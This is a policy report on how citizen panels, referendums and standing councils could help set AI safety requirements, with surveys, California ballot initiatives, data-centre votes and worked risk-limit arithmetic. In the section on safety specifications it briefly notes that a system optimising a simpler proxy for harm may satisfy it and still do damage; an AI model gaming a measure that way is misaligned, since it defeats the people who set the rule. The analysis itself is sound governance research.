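In Oregon, people rated the review panels fairly well compared with other institutions. Warren and Gastil cite a 2014 online survey of just over 1,000 voters in which 48 per cent rated the panels' judgment as good or very good. Criminal juries scored the same, the state legislature 36 per cent and Congress 19 per cent. Congress is a low standard for comparison, however, and about half of the respondents did not give the panels a good rating.

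According to an abstract on The Living Library, survey experiments on citizen panels in three US states found that respondents were on average unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Specific information about the panels' design did not make them seem more legitimate. One result suggested that hearing about balanced testimony from both campaigns reduced trust, perhaps because the mention of partisans reminded people of ordinary politics. People of colour, poorer people and younger people trusted the panels more than white, richer and older people did.

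Pow, van Dijk and Marien, whose study Lafont discusses, found that respondents were more likely to accept an assembly's outcome if they thought its members were like them, even after controlling for whether they liked the outcome. Respondents wanted members who shared the trait most relevant to the topic, but also members from the opposing camp. Lafont takes this as a sign that the public doesn't see ordinary citizens as interchangeable. The study didn't assign perceived similarity at random, so it may partly reflect a general willingness to trust.

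A government takes a risk when it asks a panel for advice it may not follow. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested this in an online survey experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, using a panel raised political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations and lowered support when the government did not adopt them.

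Politicians who doubt that they can act on a panel's advice may therefore do better not to convene one. But the finding concerns refusals by a government, and people may react differently when a panel's proposal loses a popular vote, because they had a say in the decision.

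## How AI safety requirements are adopted now, and what panels and ballots have contributed

As of November 2026, no AI safety requirement appears to have passed through a panel chosen by lot and then a binding vote. An AI safety requirement is a rule that an AI system or its developer must satisfy, such as a prohibition, a limit on risk or a duty to be audited. Legislatures, the European Union and developers now write these rules. Several panels have discussed AI, but nobody had a clear duty to respond to them. In California, the sponsors of two proposals on AI safety withdrew them before they went to a vote.

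### Who writes the rules

In the United States, the states have done much of the lawmaking. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, covers chatbots that children use. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* describes it as the first US law to require independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments.

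Illinois legislators also considered audits of AI developers in SB 315. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

Residents can testify to a committee on such bills, write to their representatives or vote them out. Experts often contribute earlier. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, grew out of an expert report (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A legislature could consult a panel at that earlier stage, or attach one to a committee while it can still amend the bill, as the New South Wales parliament did with its juries on energy.

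The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding law in all member states. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand developers, academics, civil-society groups and others contributed. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

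The code leaves each developer to define which systemic risks it considers acceptable and to justify its criteria. That would be an obvious question for a panel, because the people exposed to the risk have as much at stake as the engineers. The European Commission must already give a reasoned reply within six months to any European Citizens' Initiative that collects a million signatures from EU citizens, though it doesn't have to propose a law. This duty resembles the one in Ostbelgien, but the request comes from people who organised a petition rather than people who studied the question together.

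Developers also write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. A company can change its framework after adopting it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in its April 2025 framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly, but it would not need anyone's permission to make one.

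SB 53 restricts this freedom a little. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Californians have no meeting with developers equivalent to the public meeting in Ostbelgien, where the citizens who wrote a recommendation can question politicians about their reasons.

Otherwise, the public can influence a company's framework only if the company invites it to. Meta did something like this in 2023, when about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a deliberative poll on AI chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University report to which James Fishkin contributed, presents the results. Meta paid for the forum and was also the company whose products would have to change,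 so nothing obliged it to act on an unwelcome result.

### Four panels and no duty to answer

Governments and universities have held panels on AI too. The European panel of 2026 covered AI as one topic among several.

| Panel | Participants | Time | Recipient or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 randomly selected citizens | Three weekends | Belgian presidency of the EU |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents chosen by weighted lottery | Four days | Political authorities and the wider public |
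| Edinburgh, 2026 | 99 stakeholders | One day | Scottish and UK governments |
| European Union, 2026 | About 150 randomly selected citizens | Three sessions over three months | European Commission |

None of these recipients appears to have had a legal duty to respond. The best documented panel is the Swiss one, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre, part of the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva.

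The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking cantons and regions, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire on AI and an invitation to the assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, or about 2.5 per cent of everyone invited. The organisers then drew 40 members by a lottery that adjusted each volunteer's chances to balance age, sex, education and political position.

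The volunteers were somewhat better educated and less right-wing than the people who only answered the survey. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), 11.2 per cent of survey respondents placed themselves between 8 and 10, compared with 6.8 per cent of the volunteers. The lottery raised the share to 8.1 per cent among members, or three people. It could not correct for the nine in ten who never replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some of them from replying.

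Members met over two weekends in November 2025. They spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two members of the national parliament, and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they reduced these to five issues and set objectives for each. On the fourth they wrote proposals. The centre counts 20 proposals, though the English translation of its report lists 19. About half are for society at large and half for policymakers.

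A few of the proposals concern safety requirements. Members asked for a federal office for AI, and for legislation with an independent body to audit compliance with ethical and good-practice criteria. They also wanted a label to certify that a person had created a work, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. The audit proposal doesn't specify which developers would face an audit, what standard they would have to meet or what would happen if they failed. This is not surprising, since members had chosen the topics themselves and had one day for drafting. Parliament would have to settle these details before anyone could vote on a text.

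The assembly gave loss of control over AI less attention than the survey results would suggest. Sixty-three per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than were worried about job losses. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to loss of control. Its preamble called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously, but the assembly made no proposal for such limits.

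The organiser also had an interest in the outcome. A professor from the AI Center gave the main introduction and spoke again on the second day. In one of their proposals, the members called for lasting state funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. This doesn't mean the centre steered the members, who rated its neutrality 9.8 out of 11. Survey respondents also trusted universities more than any other institution before any of them had met a speaker. But a company whose assembly produced the same result would have faced obvious questions about capture, which an independent host would have avoided.

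The organisers present the proposals as a basis for discussion and plan to look for ways to bring them into future debates. Under Swiss law, supporters can bring a constitutional amendment to a binding national vote by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months, but someone would first have to turn the proposals into a constitutional text.

According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the Edinburgh event was a "stakeholder assembly" with participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Many of them belonged to organisations that governments already consult, so the event shouldn't count as evidence of what randomly selected residents would recommend, even though it had as many participants as Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had ordinary members.

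The participants wanted a law requiring any private company with access to Scottish health service data to show a public benefit, and clearer rules on who is legally responsible when AI contributes to a harmful clinical decision. They also asked the UK government to create a standing citizens' assembly on AI. The organisers had the expertise to run such an assembly but no power to establish one, and the governments did not have to reply.

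The 2024 Belgian panel had a closer connection to government. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* describes it as the first citizens' assembly organised as part of an EU presidency. The country holding the presidency chairs meetings of national ministers for six months before another country takes over. Belgium's turn ended that June, so the government that hosted the panel soon lost its main opportunity to put the recommendations on the EU's agenda.

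The most recent panel finished in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that its members, who came from all 27 EU countries, gave the Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democratic life. The Commission replied that the proposals would inform its work on "democratic resilience". This early response may lead to more, but it doesn't commit the Commission to accept or reject any particular recommendation. The panel covered AI alongside media literacy, inequality, crisis preparedness and several other subjects.

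### Plans for a global assembly

Many of the risks from AI cross borders, so some researchers want panels to do the same. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five options based on interviews and workshops held in 2024:

- a panel that reviews the results of international AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly on AI;
- a series of local discussions in different parts of the world;
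- an online process that gathers contributions from large numbers of people;
- adding AI to the agenda of panels that already exist for other purposes.

The first option is closest to Oregon's review, because the panel would comment on a text that others had written and were already discussing. An independent assembly could choose its own questions but would have more trouble getting anyone to act on its answers. No global electorate or parliament exists to ratify its proposals, so it would have to persuade national governments one at a time.

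The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes linking local deliberation to international meetings on AI, and warns that AI governance could otherwise lack legitimacy and provoke a public backlash. Governments at a summit could agree to answer a citizen panel's recommendations in writing without giving up any power, but they would still have to pass laws at home before any recommendation bound a developer.

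### California's initiatives on AI

Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* described proposals that were awaiting official titles in late 2025. None of them reached the ballot, though at the time it seemed that Californians might be the first in the country to vote on regulating AI. The California Secretary of State lists 14 statewide measures for November 2026, and none of their titles mentions AI.

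One of the five would have created a state AI safety commission with seven appointed members who had specified expertise. Companies with advanced AI systems would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding what their systems could do. The commission could have limited the expansion if a plan was inadequate, and it could have audited and fined companies. Voters would therefore have approved the commission and its powers, while its expert members decided how much safety was enough. A second initiative proposed a different AI commission, and Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* reports that it also failed to reach the ballot.

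Alexander Oldham filed the safety commission initiative on 1 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The state cleared it for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later. The initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures. Oldham would have had to collect about 7,700 a day to meet 17 April, the submission date the state suggested for a check by random sample. That is very hard without paid collectors, which may partly explain the withdrawal, but his reasons are unclear. It is also unclear who, if anyone, was funding him.

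The measure on children and chatbots had much wealthier backers. It began as two rival initiatives, one from OpenAI and one from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media and technology. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each stated that whichever measure won more Yes votes would prevail. A company could use such a clause to defeat strict rules without persuading anyone to vote against them, as long as its own milder proposal won more Yes votes.

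The two sponsors merged their proposals in January 2026. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children and prevented chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them (Common Sense Media, 2026). It would also have required independent safety audits, with the results going to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)*.

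The Gentle Light, a news summary site, reported that two unnamed people said OpenAI would put at least $10 million into the campaign. Official campaign finance records would be better evidence. If the figure is right, a company that the measure would regulate was prepared to be a major funder of the campaign to pass it. Such funding would worry people, and Oregon bars companies from funding its citizen panels for much the same reason, but that rule doesn't apply to ballot campaigns.

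LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety groups objected to the measure. They said it would shield technology companies from accountability and that the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it later. Such a requirement protects a good rule from lobbyists, but it could also keep a bad one in place in a field that changes every few months.

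By 12 February OpenAI had dropped the initiative. Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), two groups that had prepared to oppose it, welcomed the decision and said they would also fight any attempt to pass the same text as a law. In September the legislature's own measure, SB 1119, became law with OpenAI's public support. Pinterest also supported it (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

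The initiative may have influenced the law. According to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026), the sponsors hoped in January that the legislature would act first. California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative until it officially qualifies, 131 days before the election, so they can offer to drop it in exchange for a law, as the sponsor of a privacy initiative did in 2018. But OpenAI gave up its measure seven months before Newsom signed SB 1119, so it was no longer pending when the legislature finished its work. Other pressures were strong, including the suicide of Adam Raine, the teenager legislators named the law after. His parents are suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT told him.

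### Forty-one votes on data centres

In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI systems, along with much of the rest of the internet. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results in favour of limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

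Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, they required a public vote on any development that exceeds a set limit for land, water or electricity use. The electricity limit is 20 megawatts. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory.

Bonatesta's more detailed list doesn't support the claim in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. For instance, Mother Jones reports that nearly 80 per cent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, moved to restrict data centres, but every Illinois measure on Bonatesta's list was non-binding. State law may also protect projects already approved, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*.

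These votes restrict where companies can build and how much power they can use, mostly because residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and land. They are not AI safety requirements in the usual sense, since a developer can train the same model in another county with no additional safeguards. Still, the results weaken the argument that technical rules are unsuitable for a ballot, because voters were willing to adopt a numerical limit. The most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Voters may not have understood why the cap was 25 rather than 50, and no citizen panel appears to have studied any of the measures for them.

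More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, a campaign group cited by Mother Jones. The group is on one side of the dispute, and we can't tell from a ratio how much either side spent. Mother Jones also reports that Elon Musk spent 474 million dollars on the midterms, but that money supported Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, so it shouldn't be counted as spending on the local measures. If the ratio is even roughly right, the side that spent far more lost nearly every vote. The companies may find it harder to win over people who would live next to a data centre than voters deciding on an unfamiliar rule about AI audits. Three more local votes on data centres follow in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North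 Dakota.

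## Which coupling suits which kind of AI safety requirement

The voters who capped data centres at 25 megawatts set a limit that anyone can check against a meter. The chance that an AI system will help someone build a biological weapon can't be measured that directly. A rule about that chance combines a choice about how much danger people will tolerate with a technical assessment of how dangerous the system is. Citizens have a good claim to make the choice, but not to settle the technical question, so the right design for a requirement depends largely on how far the two can be separated.

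### What a safety specification leaves people to decide

A research programme called guaranteed safe AI tries to separate them formally. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't show that a powerful system is safe, because testers may miss a serious failure. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components:

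- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, assuming that the world model is correct, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The definition leaves open who should deliberate and how the result would become binding, and a citizen panel and a ratifying body might fill that gap. They present their approach as a research agenda and admit that each component is hard to build for systems that work in open-ended settings.

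One example is a specification for screening synthetic DNA orders, which requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens and accept those with beneficial uses. Biologists have to work out which sequences are dangerous, and engineers have to prove that the system catches them, but neither can determine on technical grounds how cautious the system should be. Suppose one setting refuses 100 harmless orders a year and lets through two dangerous ones, while a stricter setting refuses 5,000 harmless orders and lets through one. A panel could reasonably choose between them, because the choice depends on how people weigh delayed medical research against the extra danger.

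The separation is rarely that clean. People disagree about borderline cases of "harm", so an engineer who defines it precisely enough for a proof settles some of those disagreements. Engineers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a system that optimises for the measure may satisfy it and still do damage. In another of the examples, a self-driving car has ranked rules. The ranking determines what the car does when it can't obey them all, so choosing the ranking is a moral choice even though it appears in an engineering document.

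Irish ministers changed the meaning of a panel's recommendation on care when they replaced a duty with a promise to "strive". Engineers could accidentally change a recommendation's meaning when they translate it into formal logic. Recalling the panel would help, but few members could read the formula, so they would have to judge cases instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate examples on which two candidate specifications disagree. Their aim is to improve specifications, but a panel could also use these examples to say which result it had intended.

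Dalrymple and colleagues expect their approach to make democratic oversight easier, since outsiders can inspect a written specification and challenge its assumptions. Outsiders with the right training can do this, but most voters asked to approve a formal text would have to defer almost blindly to whoever translated the principle into it. It makes more sense for them to vote on the principle in plain language and leave the formal text to a body that can correct it.

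### Four kinds of requirement

For choosing a procedure, AI safety requirements fall roughly into four kinds. This division is this report's own analysis, not a published scheme.

- A prohibition rules out an action or use altogether, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons.
- A risk threshold states a probability and severity of harm above which a developer may not proceed.
- A formal specification states what a system must never do, or must always ensure, precisely enough for a mathematical proof.
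- Rules on audit and enforcement determine who inspects developers, what the inspectors can demand to see and what happens after a breach.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from the capability thresholds that several leading developers rely on. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a system needs additional safeguards, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. It is easier to test than a risk threshold, but it doesn't show how much danger remains. The paper recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is the only step that concerns what people are willing to bear. The next steps are to model how a capability could lead to harm and to use that analysis to help set the capability threshold.

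That step has no purely technical answer, because someone has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely, so it treats one large accident as worse than ten small ones with the same total deaths. A panel might agree or disagree with that judgment.

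Developers have mostly set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than developers to set thresholds, because other people bear the harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. A third party could be a regulator or a standards body, so the survey is stronger evidence for taking the decision away from companies than for giving it to a citizen panel.

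### Five questions to ask about a rule

The answers below are also analysis, and a particular rule may not fit them exactly.

| | Prohibition | Risk threshold | Formal specification | Audit and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a value choice? | Mostly | The level is, the estimate isn't | Partly, and often out of sight | Partly |
| Can it be a yes-or-no question? | Yes, if the definition is clear | Yes, once someone has proposed a number | No | The principle can, the details can't |
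| How often must it change? | Rarely | The overall limit rarely, its application often | With each new kind of system or use | Often |
| Does the harm stay within the voting territory? | Seldom | Seldom | Depends on the use | Seldom, and inspectors' powers may stop at the border |
| Who gains from capture? | Developers who want exceptions, and rivals of the firms it restricts | Developers who can produce low estimates | Whoever translates the principle | Developers who choose their own auditors, and firms that sell audits |

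*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the moral case for a company or regulator to hand a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects third parties who can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of its examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. These criteria help to show whether the public should have a say, but the choice between a ballot and a standing council depends more on whether the rule fits a yes-or-no question and how often it has to change.

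They also distinguish six levels of democratic control, according to how much power the authority has given up:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which convenes it when it likes |
| L2 | Writes a complete rule that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under criteria fixed in advance |
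| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a stated condition occurs |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles that an AI system should follow, and later used one of the group's clauses to train a released model. Ovadya and colleagues place this at about L1. They think it could have reached L2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would accept or reject the group's proposals.

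An Irish assembly is at L1 on this scale, although the referendum after it is binding. Ostbelgien is harder to place because its law guarantees regular panels without politicians having to request them, which resembles L4, but the recommendations aren't binding. The scale is ordered as if an authority gives up control of the result before control of the timing. The opposite order has an advantage for safety rules, because a regulator couldn't avoid a subject by never convening a panel but could still refuse a recommendation that wouldn't work.

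### The Irish path for lasting principles

A panel followed by a referendum suits a principle that should outlast several governments and that voters can understand without a technical annex. Examples include a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, an overall ceiling on risk, and a rule that no company may certify the safety of its own most dangerous systems.

The case for a referendum on AI is weaker than it was for abortion in Ireland, where the constitution prevented parliament from acting alone. A parliament that can already regulate AI by ordinary law doesn't need a referendum to start. A referendum adds most when voters also want to bind later parliaments. They may have good reason to, because a government that wants investment from AI companies, or uses AI in its own police and army, has a stake in weak rules, much as political parties have a stake in election rules.

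Binding later parliaments also makes mistakes harder to correct. A ban written with chatbots in mind could miss later systems or cover harmless ones. Ovadya and colleagues point out that a binding decision can expire after a set period, such as two years, or when a model passes a particular test. Two years would be very short for a constitutional principle, but a new panel and vote after ten years would limit the damage from a bad text.

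Voters can also reject a principle because it is too vague. The phrase "unacceptable risk" on a ballot paper would draw the same complaint of vagueness as "durable relationships" did in Ireland. A government that puts an AI principle to voters should therefore also publish its first detailed rules, as Ireland's did before the abortion vote, but keep them out of the ballot text so that it can change them later.

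The stage between the panel and the ballot is the easiest to capture, because a developer that failed to persuade 99 citizens needs only to persuade a minister to soften a clause. Recalling the panel to comment on the final wording would at least expose the change.

### A statement where a ballot is already due

An Oregon-type panel doesn't depend on a minister to pass on its conclusions, but it cannot change the sponsors' wording of the measure. It would suit a prohibition or an audit duty that is already going to a vote. If California's two rival initiatives on children and chatbots had both reached the ballot, a panel could have used its page to explain how the milder one could cancel the stricter one.

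The panel's statement would be harder to write for a measure on AI risk than for one on prison sentences. The experiments on Oregon-type reviews tested whether readers could tell true claims from false ones, but many claims about AI risk have no agreed answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus on the most capable general-purpose systems. It separates problems on which experts disagree from those on which experts agree but companies don't follow the agreed practice.

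A review panel could use the same distinction. If developers neglect an accepted practice, the panel could report that as a finding. On an unsettled question, it could honestly report only the range of expert estimates and the reasons for the disagreement. Some voters would finish the page less sure how to vote, as readers of the statement on Measure 73 did. That is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it may disappoint anyone hoping for guidance.

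A review panel's work also ends before polling day. If voters approve a numerical limit, somebody else has to keep it up to date.

### A standing council for revision

Formal specifications and audit rules need regular revision. Each year, a council like Ostbelgien's could choose one part of the rules to re-examine, convene a panel and send the panel's recommendations to a parliament or regulator that must respond. Unlike voters, that body could accept some recommendations and reject others.

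In the blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. Citizens would decide which values to pursue and how much risk to accept, help to set limits on emergency action in advance, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent, requires expertise, and involves details that could be dangerous to share. Nobody appears to have tried the whole scheme. Ostbelgien's experience suggests that the later review would be the hardest part for citizens, since council members there left follow-up to the secretariat. An AI council would need its own staff for this review, who shouldn't work for the regulator under review.

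Capture is a bigger danger for an AI council than for one that discusses care or housing, because many of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that build them. The council in Ostbelgien never challenged its staff's shortlist of experts. If an AI council did the same, the list could easily favour the industry without anyone intending it. The council could require witnesses to disclose who pays them and let critics of the industry name some of the speakers, much as Oregon's rules guarantee both sides a hearing.

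### Can people without expertise decide?

Critics object that non-experts will make poor decisions about a technology they don't understand. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, but argue that many decisions about AI, including what goals to give a system, depend heavily on values. They add that citizens' assemblies have produced informed decisions on problems of similar complexity.

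The Swiss assembly on AI supports only part of that reply, because its call for independent audits was vague. A panel considering a risk threshold would need a much narrower question. It would probably also need more than the Swiss assembly's four days, closer to the five weekends that the Irish assembly spent on abortion.

A stronger objection is that people can't choose a level of risk without a view on the estimates. Someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster might refuse it on learning that the true figure could be 100 times higher. The panel should therefore vote on conditional questions, such as whether it would still accept the limit if the danger were 100 times greater than the experts estimated. Members would then decide how cautious to be without judging which expert is right.

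### Thirteen months against seven

Critics also say that panels and referendums are too slow for AI. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the first it judged "Critical". With the right tools and access, this model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ireland took longer than those seven months to get from a panel's final vote to a referendum, with 13 months for abortion and 25 for marriage.

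The seven months cover a single step by one company on its own scale, so they don't establish a rate. The comparison also matters much more for some rules than for others. A ballot on a capability threshold or a list of safeguards could be out of date before the votes are counted. Koessler and colleagues describe risk thresholds as future-proof, because a limit on harm doesn't specify which safety measures a company must use. Such a limit could still be current after a 13-month process, and so could a well-drafted prohibition.

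A government could move faster than Ireland did, but not by enough to change this. The average panel in the OECD's collection met over six or seven weeks, and Ireland's Electoral Commission wants at least 16 weeks between the publication of an amendment and the vote. Together these take more than five months, not counting the time needed to recruit members or debate in parliament.

Emergencies leave even less time. On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in the same model, and it confirmed them 25 days later. A panel that first met on the day of the warning and followed the average timetable would not have finished by then.

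Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes needn't be slow, and that an L4 process could handle recurring urgent situations. But in their own decision tool, emergencies are a reason to hand over less power. Xiyue's idea of setting limits in advance is more practical. In 2025, for example, a panel and a parliament could have barred developers from releasing a model at this level until an independent auditor had approved its safeguards. The rule would have applied on 1 September without another meeting. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, but it decided for itself when they were good enough.

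### People who have no vote

Nuclear regulators can set risk thresholds by distance from a power station. In the United States, one threshold covers people within a mile of the plant and another covers the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold for AI may need to have no geographic limit, because developers offer their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

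This weakens the democratic case for a national vote. A country of five million people has about 0.06 per cent of the world's population, so nearly everyone exposed to its riskiest systems would have no say. The harm from an error also varies between countries. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could withstand may be catastrophic elsewhere.

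The objection applies mainly to weak limits. An electorate can fairly accept costs to its own companies and consumers to protect foreigners, but it can't consent to danger on their behalf. A national panel should therefore hear from people abroad, and its country should let domestic votes strengthen any international minimum standard but not weaken it. Most AI risks have no such standard yet, so for now this would depend on each country's self-restraint.

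A strict country may also lose business to a lax one without making anyone safer. The certificates proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues would partly address this by letting countries check each other's systems against a shared specification with little need for trust, as inspections have done for nuclear treaties. A country could then make part of its rule depend on verified compliance in other countries. But this requires the technical programme to succeed and rival governments to agree on a specification, and neither is certain.

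### One risk limit, from the panel to the yearly review

Suppose a country licenses ten advanced AI systems and has to limit each system's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills 10,000 people. The options are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. British nuclear regulation applies both figures to one person's yearly risk of death from one plant. It treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Because these limits concern a single person's death, they are no precedent for accepting the same chance of a catastrophe.

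If each system has a yearly chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰,

because ten systems running for 20 years give 200 system-years. With the looser limit this is about 2 per cent, or 1 in 50. With the stricter one it is about 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. The expected number of deaths is about 200 in the first case and two in the second.

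The panel would hear the drawbacks of the stricter limit, including useful systems that would be delayed or never released. It should choose an acceptable total risk rather than a risk per system, because the number of systems can grow. A hundred systems that each met the looser limit would have an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 20 years. The panel should also ask whether the systems share components. If one flaw would make all ten systems fail together, the chance of a catastrophe at the looser limit falls to about 0.2 per cent, but any catastrophe would involve all ten.

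Suppose the panel recommends a total of no more than 1 in 5,000 over 20 years. If parliament ratifies the limit, it can debate other figures. If voters ratify it, a single yes-or-no question could defeat the strict limit even though most of them want some limit. Two questions would avoid this. The first would ask whether to have a limit, and the second, open to everyone, would ask which of two figures to use if the first passes.

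Each year a regulator would then translate the total into a limit for each system. A chance of 1 in 5,000 over 20 years works out to roughly 1 in 100,000 a year for all the systems together.

| Licensed systems | Yearly limit for each system |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 2,500,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

Experience can't show whether a system meets its risk limit. After 20 years with ten systems and no catastrophe, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk per system was below about 1.5 per cent, which is 150 times the looser limit. The regulator would have to estimate the risk from models, expert judgment and near misses, and developers gain if the estimates are low.

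As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, the steps might run from forming the idea to releasing the weapon. No single assessor then controls the result, but small errors in the same direction multiply. If five assessors each understate their step by a factor of two and a half, the final estimate is almost 100 times too low, enough to make a system at the looser limit appear to meet the stricter one.

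A formal proof has a similar weakness, because it holds only if the world model is right. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being wrong in a way that matters, a proof that the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000 supports a guarantee of only about 1 in 1,000.

For these reasons Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. That advice is hard to reconcile with a limit that voters have made binding. One possible solution is to have the limit bind the regulator instead of each licence. The regulator would have to set capability thresholds and safeguards that it believes will keep the total risk below the limit, publish its reasoning, and answer questions from a standing citizens' council in a yearly review. The regulator could tighten the limit per system as more systems arrived, but only the body that ratified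 the total limit could raise it.

The ratified text also needs a default for a system whose risk nobody can credibly estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues would make developers prove that systems above a certain level of risk or capability are safe, so such a system would get no licence. A government more worried about losing the benefits might allow it with extra monitoring. The panel should choose the default at the start, because with current methods of estimating risk, the default could apply to most of the systems the rule is meant to cover.
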